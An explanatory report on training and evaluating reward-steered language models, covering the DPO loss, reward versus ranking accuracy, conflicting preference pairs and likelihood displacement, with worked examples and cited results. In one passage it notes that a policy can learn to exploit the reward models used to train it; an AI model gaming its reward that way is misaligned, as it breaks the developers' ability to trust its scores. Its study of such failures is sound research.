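# Training metrics and generation quality in reward-steered language models

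## Reward-steered models and the two ways of measuring them

Developers train a reward-steered language model on several reward signals at once, so that a user can decide afterwards how much each signal counts. For example, the user of an assistant trained for helpfulness and harmlessness sets two weights that sum to 1, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and can change them before the next question without retraining the model. The list of weights is called the preference setting, or w.

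The developers of an ordinary chat model settle this balance before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues argued in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that this makes the trade-off hard for anyone else to see. A steerable model lets the user choose the balance instead.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) includes the answers that one such model, LambdaMix, gave at three settings to a question about popular manipulation techniques in marketing. Two separate models scored each answer, and higher scores are better.

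| Weight on helpfulness | What the model wrote | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines, offers ethical marketing strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity claims ("Only 2 left!"), warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explains anchoring (a high "original price" beside the discounted one), keeps an ethical remark | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Helpfulness rises with its weight. Harmlessness drops and then partly recovers, so the middle of the three settings produced the least harmless answer. One prompt is weak evidence about a model, and developers look at averages over many. Still, the table shows that setting a weight does not guarantee the intended result, so someone has to check the model's outputs.

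### Preference pairs and reward models

In this kind of training, the language model is a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over the possible answers y to a prompt x. The policy assigns some probability to every text, including texts it will almost never generate. A developer can therefore compute the probability of any existing answer without having the model generate anything.

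The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected, typically by a person. The label depends on the criterion that person used. For example, a refusal to discuss marketing tricks may be chosen for harmlessness but rejected for helpfulness. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses BeaverTails, a dataset that records these two judgements separately for each pair.

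From the pairs developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r(x, y). They often build it from the language model itself, with one extra layer on top that outputs the number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

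Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. So a helpfulness reward of 5.7 means little on its own, and one point of helpfulness isn't necessarily worth one point of harmlessness.

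### Reward minus β times KL

The next step is to make the policy produce answers with high reward. Developers do not simply maximize the reward, because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it saw in training. They add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which reward training starts:

maximize: average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(policy, reference)

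Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. If the only possible answers are refusing and explaining, and the reference model picks each half the time, a policy that explains 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference model. A policy that always explains has 0.69, and an unchanged policy has 0. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

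The problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If explaining earns one point more than refusing in the example, the best policy explains 73% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of explaining, so a small β only weakly restrains the policy. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses an even smaller β of 0.01, with rewards scaled to run roughly from 0 to 1.

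Reinforcement learning is the usual way to approach this optimum. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Several rewards become one

With two rewards the objective keeps its form. A weighted sum takes the place of the single reward:

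R(x, y) = w₁ × helpfulness(x, y) + w₂ × harmlessness(x, y)

The KL penalty is unchanged. Among the three marketing answers, the sum is highest for the refusal when helpfulness has a weight below about 0.46, and for the anchoring answer above that. The scarcity answer never has the highest sum, because the anchoring answer beats it on both scores, yet the model wrote the scarcity answer at equal weights.

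That is less serious than it looks, because LambdaMix rescales each reward within a group of answers to the same prompt before adding them. Rescaling is common because reward models share no unit. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales every reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset, while Gupta and colleagues rescale theirs to a common range. A setting of 0.7 and 0.3 may therefore mean different things in different systems, even when the reward models are identical.

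The straightforward way to serve many users is to train a specialist, a separate model, for each preference setting. Zhou and colleagues do this with a multi-objective version of DPO. Each of their models has a fixed balance between rewards, so users can change the balance only by switching models. Covering the settings in steps of 0.1 takes 11 models for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Steering methods try to cover the same settings with one model, or with one per reward.

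### Where the weights enter

MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the weights into the prompt as a line before the question, such as "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3". During training, the algorithm draws weights at random and samples two answers from the current policy, with that line in the prompt. It then scores both answers by the weighted sum of their rewards, labels the better one as chosen and takes a DPO step. The reward models receive the question without the line. Yang and colleagues put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. They add each existing answer's scores to its prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer. At inference, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores. In the version they chose for two rewards, a weight of 0.5 or more becomes the highest score in the training data, and a smaller weight w becomes the score a fraction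 2w of the way from the lowest to the highest. A user who sets helpfulness to 0.7 and harmlessness to 0.3 therefore requests the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up the range.

A model can be given target scores that no response could meet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to SteerLM, an earlier method that also conditions on scores, in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. Their example is a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and minimum length. Such a summary may not exist, in which case the model's behaviour is unpredictable. The same objection seems to apply to Rewards-in-Context at equal weights, where its formula sets both target scores to the maximum. Wang and colleagues put relative priorities into the prompt, though theirs need not sum to 1 and can be negative. For example, a user who wants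 useful, short answers can set 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity.

Another approach changes the network instead of the prompt. Rame and colleagues train one specialist per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters without further training, using, for example, 0.7 of the helpfulness specialist and 0.3 of the harmlessness specialist. This works only if the averaged network scores, on every reward, at least as well as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores, a condition they call linear mode connectivity. Their experiments supported the condition, but they could prove it only approximately, in a simplified case where the specialists' parameters stay close together. The condition fails for networks trained from scratch. Gupta and colleagues describe conditional language policy, which also mixes parameters but samples weights during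 training and optimizes for several rewards together. LambdaMix does something similar with one adapter per objective, where an adapter is a small set of extra parameters on top of a frozen base model. The preference setting determines how strongly each adapter acts, both when the model writes its training answers and when the algorithm weights their rewards.

Other methods combine predictions during generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a new probability distribution. Karouzos and Aletras describe multi-objective decoding, which combines the predictions of specialist policies, and GenARM, which guides a frozen policy with separate reward models. The exact solution above gives some reason to expect that combining specialists can work. If each specialist is optimal for its own reward, with the same β and the same reference model,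 then raising each one's probability for an answer to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling gives the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. This identity holds for whole answers, and a token-by-token combination only approximates it. Gupta and colleagues also list multi-objective decoding as slower to run and as requiring specialists that share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

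### Fixed text and generated text

However the weights enter, a developer can measure the resulting model in two ways.

The developer can compute how probable the policy makes existing answers. The ordinary DPO loss is calculated this way, and so is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues present it as an advantage that their training needs no sampling from the model. Ideally the answers in the pairs come from the reference model, but in practice developers like to reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from another system. For the marketing question, a pair might hold a careful explanation and a pushy one. The loss falls when the careful text becomes more probable relative to the pushy text, even though the assistant may never write anything close to either.

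Alternatively, the developer picks a preference setting, prompts the model, and has a reward model, a judge or a person score the text it writes. This is the text that users see. It changes with the setting, so a steered model has different scores at different settings. Karouzos and Aletras test eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and at each one they average the scores over one answer per test prompt. One setting beats another if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. The settings that no other setting beats form the model's Pareto front.

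Ordinary DPO computes training metrics on fixed text and test metrics on generated text. Online methods generate new answers as they train, so their training metrics also depend on generated text. MO-ODPO minimizes a DPO loss on pairs of answers that the policy has just written. LambdaMix scores a group of fresh answers for every training prompt. Rewards-in-Context starts with answers from a dataset and later has the model write more, discarding those that fall below a threshold on every reward, so it computes its later loss on selected text, some of which the model wrote. A reader has to look up the method to know whether a loss curve was computed on dataset answers, the model's own, or both.

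Rewards on text generated during training are closer to what users see, but they do not replace a test, partly because the prompts are training prompts. The mix of preference settings may also shift during training. LambdaMix starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range, so its average rewards at two points in training can refer to different requests. The scores also come from the same reward models used to train the policy, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can learn to exploit them. They therefore had a separate language model compare 1,000 answers from their method and its rivals, showing it each pair in both orders and counting a verdict only if it was the same both times. Karouzos and Aletras used the same scorers for training and evaluation on one of the tasks they report, which was rewriting comments to reveal less about their writers.

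## Loss, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

During DPO training, the loss falls and the reward accuracy rises. Both metrics measure how far the policy has shifted from the reference model on the training pairs. Ranking accuracy measures how often the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The other two metrics don't measure this, so they can improve while ranking accuracy stays the same.

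### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

The DPO loss comes from the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. With π* for the best policy, the solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it too expensive to compute for real text. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward:

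r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only reward differences, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which a developer can compute for any policy π from two probabilities. The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

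margin = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Bradley-Terry turns the margin into a predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer, σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward and margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, on every pair in every dataset. Each step then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the model could degenerate.

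Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, so an untrained policy scores 50%. If ties count as wrong, the same policy scores 0%. Two reward accuracy curves can therefore start at different values solely because of how ties are counted.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which π(chosen) is at least as high as π(rejected). The definition does not involve the reference model. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a model generates text from π, not from the ratio π/π_ref.

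Papers use these names inconsistently, so a metric's formula is a safer guide than its name. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a "reward accuracy" based on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, which this report calls ranking accuracy. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), the "reward margin" is the difference between the two log-probabilities under the current policy, also without a reference model.

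### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. Training moves these to −58 and −55.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Log-probability, trained policy | −58 | −55 | −3 |
| Change | +2 | −5 | +7 |
| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |

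The margin is 0.7, so the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen answer is 67% and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.403. Reward accuracy on this pair is 1. Training has also reduced how many times more probable the rejected answer is than the chosen one, from about 22,000 to e³, or about 20, but the rejected answer is still more probable, so ranking accuracy is 0.

Reward accuracy can also be 0 while ranking accuracy is 1. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −60, and training lowers only the chosen answer's, to −52, the margin is −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.798.

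The loss also does not show how probable the two answers are. A policy with log-probabilities of −62 and −59 has the same margin of 0.7 as the policy in the table, even though both answers are less probable than before.

### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues worked out the loss at which a pair's ranking becomes correct. Let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected answer, log [π_ref(rejected) / π_ref(chosen)]. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

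DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The proof starts by rewriting the margin as β × (log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] + c). The ranking is correct when the log term is at least 0, which means the margin is at least βc. The loss falls as the margin rises. In the worked pair c is 10, so the margin has to reach 1 and the loss has to fall to 0.313, which means a loss of 0.403 is still too high.

The threshold differs from pair to pair, because c does. At β = 0.1 it takes these values:

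| c | Reference model's odds | Loss at which the ranking is correct |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 22,000 to 1 for the chosen answer | 1.313 or less |
| 0 | even | 0.693 or less |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 for the rejected answer | 0.313 or less |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 for the rejected answer | 0.127 or less |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for the rejected answer | 0.007 or less |

An average loss of 0.4 is therefore compatible with almost any ranking accuracy. The thresholds also depend on β. For c = 10, the threshold is 0.644 at β = 0.01 and 0.00005 at β = 1, although the policy's own log-ratio has to shift by 10 units in both cases. This is why loss curves from runs with different β are not comparable.

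Large values of c arise easily because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Two long answers can differ by tens of units even if the model assigns only slightly higher probability per token to one style than the other. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest c were substantially longer than the easy ones.

The training weight does not make up for this. At the first step it is 0.5 for every pair, whatever c is. When the worked pair's margin reaches 0.7, its weight has fallen to 0.33, but the ranking is still wrong. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes DPO as having a built-in target, fixed by the reference model, that is too low for wrongly ranked pairs and too high for many correctly ranked ones. Their method replaces it with a target that adapts to each pair and puts more training effort into wrongly ranked pairs. They report better ranking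 accuracy and results on later tests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, recommend what looks like the reverse, which is to put extra weight on correctly ranked pairs. In their experiments this did better than plain DPO, while putting extra weight on misranked pairs did worse. With Llama-3-Instruct, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.2% for DPO. However, Deng and colleagues use the policy's probabilities to decide whether a pair is misranked, while Liu and colleagues use the implicit reward. The worked pair is misranked by the first definition and correctly ranked by the second, so neither paper recommends reducing its weight. The definitions explain only part of the conflict, because when a pair is misranked by both, Deng and colleagues increase its weight and Liu and colleagues reduce it.

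### What perfect training would achieve

Some rankings would stay wrong even if training found the exact optimum. According to Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues, the optimal policy's odds for the chosen answer are

reference odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

where α is the share of people who prefer that answer. In the worked pair the reference odds are 1 to 22,000. If 60% of people prefer the chosen answer, the second factor is 58 at β = 0.1, and the optimal policy still favors the rejected answer by about 380 to 1. If 80% prefer it, the factor is about a million and the optimal policy favors the chosen answer by 48 to 1. The break-even point is 73%. So a wrong ranking is not always a training failure. With a narrow majority and a strong reference model, it is the optimum.

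Chen and colleagues used this formula to compute an idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the optimal policy would rank correctly. This required several votes per pair, so they used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. They then measured the ranking accuracy of four preference-tuned models on the same pairs, using both the probability of the whole answer and the average per token.

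| Model | Measured, whole answer | Idealized | Measured, per token | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap runs from 19 points (Gemma, per token) to 59 (Llama, whole answer).

The measured columns are more reliable than the idealized ones. Chen and colleagues did not know which β each developer had used, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and took the median. They also treated a unanimous vote of four people as agreement of about 99.9%, which is generous. Under the formula, a 99.9% majority at β = 10 only doubles the odds of the preferred answer, yet for three of the four models the lowest idealized accuracy for whole answers is still at least 90%. Reference models rank about 42% of these pairs correctly, so to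 reach 90%, roughly half of all pairs would need reference probabilities within a factor of two of each other. That seems unlikely for answers dozens of tokens long. The idealized figures may therefore overstate both what training could achieve and the gap between idealized and measured accuracy.

### Ranking accuracy before and after DPO

The measured accuracies do not depend on any of this. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets and tested models from before and after preference tuning. For two of the tuned models they also tested the version from which DPO had started. These are the results for whole answers:

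| Dataset | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after | Tulu 2 before DPO | Tulu 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

DPO changed each ranking accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the accuracies are below 50% because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and the chosen answer is usually longer. Averaging per token removes this length penalty and raises the tuned models' accuracy to 51–53% on the HH-RLHF test pairs. Chen and colleagues report both accuracies but note that nobody knows how to sample text from per-token averages, so the per-token accuracy may mean little in practice.

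Their main result is that most tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The clear exception is the synthetic dataset in the last row, where the models did just as well before DPO. The models' UltraFeedback scores are low, between 1% and 4%, but they come from a harder test in which a model has to put four answers in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve about 4% of the time.

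These models may have trained on data other than HH-RLHF, so a low score on it does not prove that DPO failed to teach them their training pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore ran DPO on HH-RLHF themselves, training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew, mostly on pairs the model already ranked correctly. At the step with the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. If about half the pairs start out wrong, as the table suggests for this dataset, that adds at most 5 percentage points to ranking accuracy. Larger gains came only after the model was far into overfitting.

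This is good evidence that DPO loss can fall without correcting rankings, at least on one dataset and for pairs the model has seen. It does not show that the resulting models are bad, and Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They note that a model could rank pairs very well and still write poor text, and in their runs win rate eventually fell while ranking accuracy was still rising.

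### Later results

The tuned models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024. Later work covers newer models but uses different data and measures, so none of it directly replicates these tests.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) comes closest to confirming the mismatch independently. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where a DPO model's implicit reward favored the chosen answer, the model gave that answer a lower per-token probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy counts all of these pairs as correct.

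The clearest counterexample comes from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. Before any tuning, Ministral-8B ranked 56.8% of the test pairs correctly on one legal dataset and 56.4% on another. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material raised these figures to 60.3% and 58.3%, and DPO raised them to 72.7% and 91.7%. Three DPO runs with different seeds scored between 71.6% and 72.7% on the first dataset, so the choice of seed does not explain the gain. The paper's explanation is that DPO optimizes the same quantity that is used to score the test. Standard DPO actually optimizes the change in that quantity relative to the reference model, which equals the quantity itself only if c is 0.

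Small values of c may distinguish the successes from the failures. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO with β = 0.1 to train 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular item, such as a bolt cutter, from a list of four or five. On prompts with new alternatives, the share of correct picks rose from 27% to 88%. The test measured choices rather than rankings of fixed pairs, but the untrained model chose almost at random, which suggests it had no strong average bias against the right item. The answers were also short. Both conditions make a ranking easy to correct under Theorem 4.1, and long, open-ended answers like those in HH-RLHF meet neither.

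A growing margin is weak evidence of progress even on new models. *Learning from Saturated Data* trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, choosing the pairs either at random or by the model's own judgement of their quality. The policy's margin grew throughout training in both cases, but with random pairs the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt stopped improving halfway through.

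### When the label depends on the weights

All of these accuracies are averages over pairs, so they depend on the mix of pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable parameter and can make the first answer more probable only by making the second less probable. The data contain 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and only 5 of each other pair. DPO assigns the three answers probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. This policy ranks 50 of the 60 pairs (83%) correctly by true reward, but it makes the best answer the least likely. Its average reward is 0.895, compared with 1 for picking an answer at random. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO's average reward is 1.17.

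The test data for a real steered language model can be lopsided in a similar way. At a given preference setting, the chosen answer in a pair is the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards. Of the three marketing answers that LambdaMix wrote, the anchoring answer is chosen over the scarcity answer at every setting, but over the refusal only when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.46. A pair whose label switches as the weights change is a conflicting pair, and only conflicting pairs can test whether a model responds to its preference weights.

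Suppose the two objectives agree on 80% of the test pairs and conflict on 20%, and a developer tests at the two extreme settings. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs, all weight on helpfulness | Conflicting pairs, all weight on harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignores the weights, always favors the more helpful answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
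| B: ignores the weights, favors each side half the time | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| C: follows the weights, makes more mistakes elsewhere | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three models have the same overall accuracy, but only C is steerable. Splitting the result by preference setting shows the problem with A, which scores 100% at one extreme and 80% at the other, but not the problem with B, which scores 90% at both. Pooling the conflicting pairs shows that both A and B score only 50% on them, but not that A always takes the same side. A developer therefore needs the accuracy on conflicting pairs at each setting.

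Scoring each conflicting pair once on each side of the weight at which its label switches gives accuracy a fixed baseline, because any model that ignores the weights gets exactly 50%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs that a model gets right on both sides. A and B score 0% on this measure, and C scores 100%.

Measuring accuracy separately at each setting requires more data. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain 200 conflicting ones in this example, enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Dividing these pairs among eleven settings would leave about 18 for each and raise the standard error to 12 points. If a reward model has scored both answers on every objective, the developer can reuse every pair at every setting, because the scores determine the label for any weights. Separate human labels, such as those in BeaverTails, determine the label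 only at the extremes, because they record which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, but not by how much.

Implicit rewards may be a poor substitute for such scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with plain DPO classified 69% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, but its implicit reward margins had a correlation of only 0.32 with the true margins. Correct ordering is enough for a single objective, but when objectives disagree about a pair, the point at which the preferred response switches also depends on the sizes of the reward differences.

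High reward accuracy on conflicting pairs does not guarantee high ranking accuracy. The worked pair, with a reference log-ratio of −10 between the first answer and the second, shows this if the first answer is more helpful and the second more harmless. The reference model has never learned to use the weights, so we assume that it gives the same probabilities at every setting. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained policy moves the log-ratio to −3. With all the weight on harmlessness, it moves it to −15. The margins are 0.7 and 0.5, both in the right direction, so reward accuracy is 100% at both settings. But the more harmless answer is also more probable at both settings, so ranking accuracy is 50%, the same as for a model that ignored the weights.

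## Probability that moves to answers outside the training pairs

The DPO loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount. The pair from the previous section, with reference log-probabilities of −60 (chosen) and −50 (rejected) and β = 0.1, shows what this can hide:

| | Training ends at −58 and −55 | Training ends at −65 and −62 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chosen answer | +2 | −5 |
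| Change in the rejected answer | −5 | −12 |
| Margin | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Reward accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen answer's probability | 7 times higher than at the start | about 150 times lower |

All four metrics are identical, but the chosen answer has become much less likely on the right. Probabilities sum to 1, so answers outside the pair have gained what these two lost. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this affects every loss that defines good behavior only by the difference between the two answers.

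A log-probability of −60 is about 1 in 10²⁶, so the lost probability is tiny, and no user would have seen this exact text. The fall still matters because the same parameters determine the probability of every answer, and whatever made this careful explanation less likely has probably affected similar explanations too. In an answer of 100 tokens, a fall of 5 in log-probability could mean that each token became 5% less likely, or that one token fell from 50% to 0.3%. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to such outlier tokens.

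### Many policies with the same loss

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) attributes the problem to having far fewer training comparisons than possible answers. The dataset had 92,000 comparisons, which constrain at most 92,000 differences between answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token answers.

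The values of log(π/π_ref) for every prompt and answer form one long vector v. Each comparison corresponds to a vector q with +1 at the chosen answer, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so the margin is β times the inner product of q and v. A change to v does not affect the loss if its inner product with every q is 0. For example, a policy can lower the log-probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a prompt by the same amount and raise the probability of an answer that appears in no comparison.

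Their smallest example has one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons. One person prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore 0.693 for the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1), although the last is strictly a limit because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. A policy that writes only the answers people compared has the same loss as one that writes only the third answer, which could be of any quality.

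The contradiction gives the loss a minimum that a policy can reach. With a single consistent comparison, the loss keeps falling toward 0 as the rejected answer becomes less likely relative to the chosen one, but it still doesn't determine either answer's absolute probability. A policy that gives the chosen answer a probability of 90% and one that gives it 1% have the same loss if both make it 1,000 times as likely as the rejected answer.

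In a reward-steered model, contradictory comparisons come from the conflicting pairs. If the policy does not yet respond to the weights, the labels of a conflicting pair at the two extreme settings contradict each other, as in the example, and the loss does not determine the combined probability of the two answers.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss can be derived from a problem whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The same loss also follows from the standard problem, whose penalty covers all possible answers and should in theory prevent probability from moving outside the dataset. Let t be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The penalty for that answer is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than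 at t = 1. Probabilities must sum to 1, so all possible answers cannot shrink to 37% of their reference probabilities at once, but the dataset's answers can if other answers gain the probability they lose.

In this second problem, every optimal policy gives each dataset answer at most 37% of its reference probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is very likely to hold when the dataset has only two answers per prompt. The proof shows that the loss alone does not rule out such a policy, but it does not show that DPO training reaches one.

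Rafailov and colleagues also ran a toy experiment to see where training moves probability in practice. A small recurrent network made three choices in a row, with three options each time, so it could produce 27 sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these and then applied DPO to a single preference between two of the three. A substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, most of it to just a few of them. The same happened with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and with IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same margin. The results were noisy, and in one DPO run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. The experiment shows that this drift can happen in a very simple system, but it does not estimate how often it happens in a language model.

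### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the drift in real language models. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell on test pairs as well as training pairs.

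Earlier explanations blamed long answers, large numbers of training pairs or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed the first two by training on one prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. These are some of the results, averaged over up to ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
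|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Displacement also occurred without the fine-tuning, so none of the three explanations is necessary. However, the table lists the largest fall at any point in training, so the worst shifts could be temporary. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the gain was in other spellings of "no".

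Their explanation starts with how a model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and it has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Here is an invented example in which that direction is (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1):

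| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 |

"No" has gained 2 points relative to "Never", so the loss falls, but "Yes" has gained the most. "No" and "Never" are both negative, and subtracting one token vector from the other cancels much of what they share. The difference can point toward the opposite meaning. The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training also changes them.

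For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along each answer in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen answer's probability.

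To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each group with a different level of CHES score. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers, so the CHES score partly reflects length, and the researchers used a length-normalized version for their next experiment.

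### Refusals that turned into compliance

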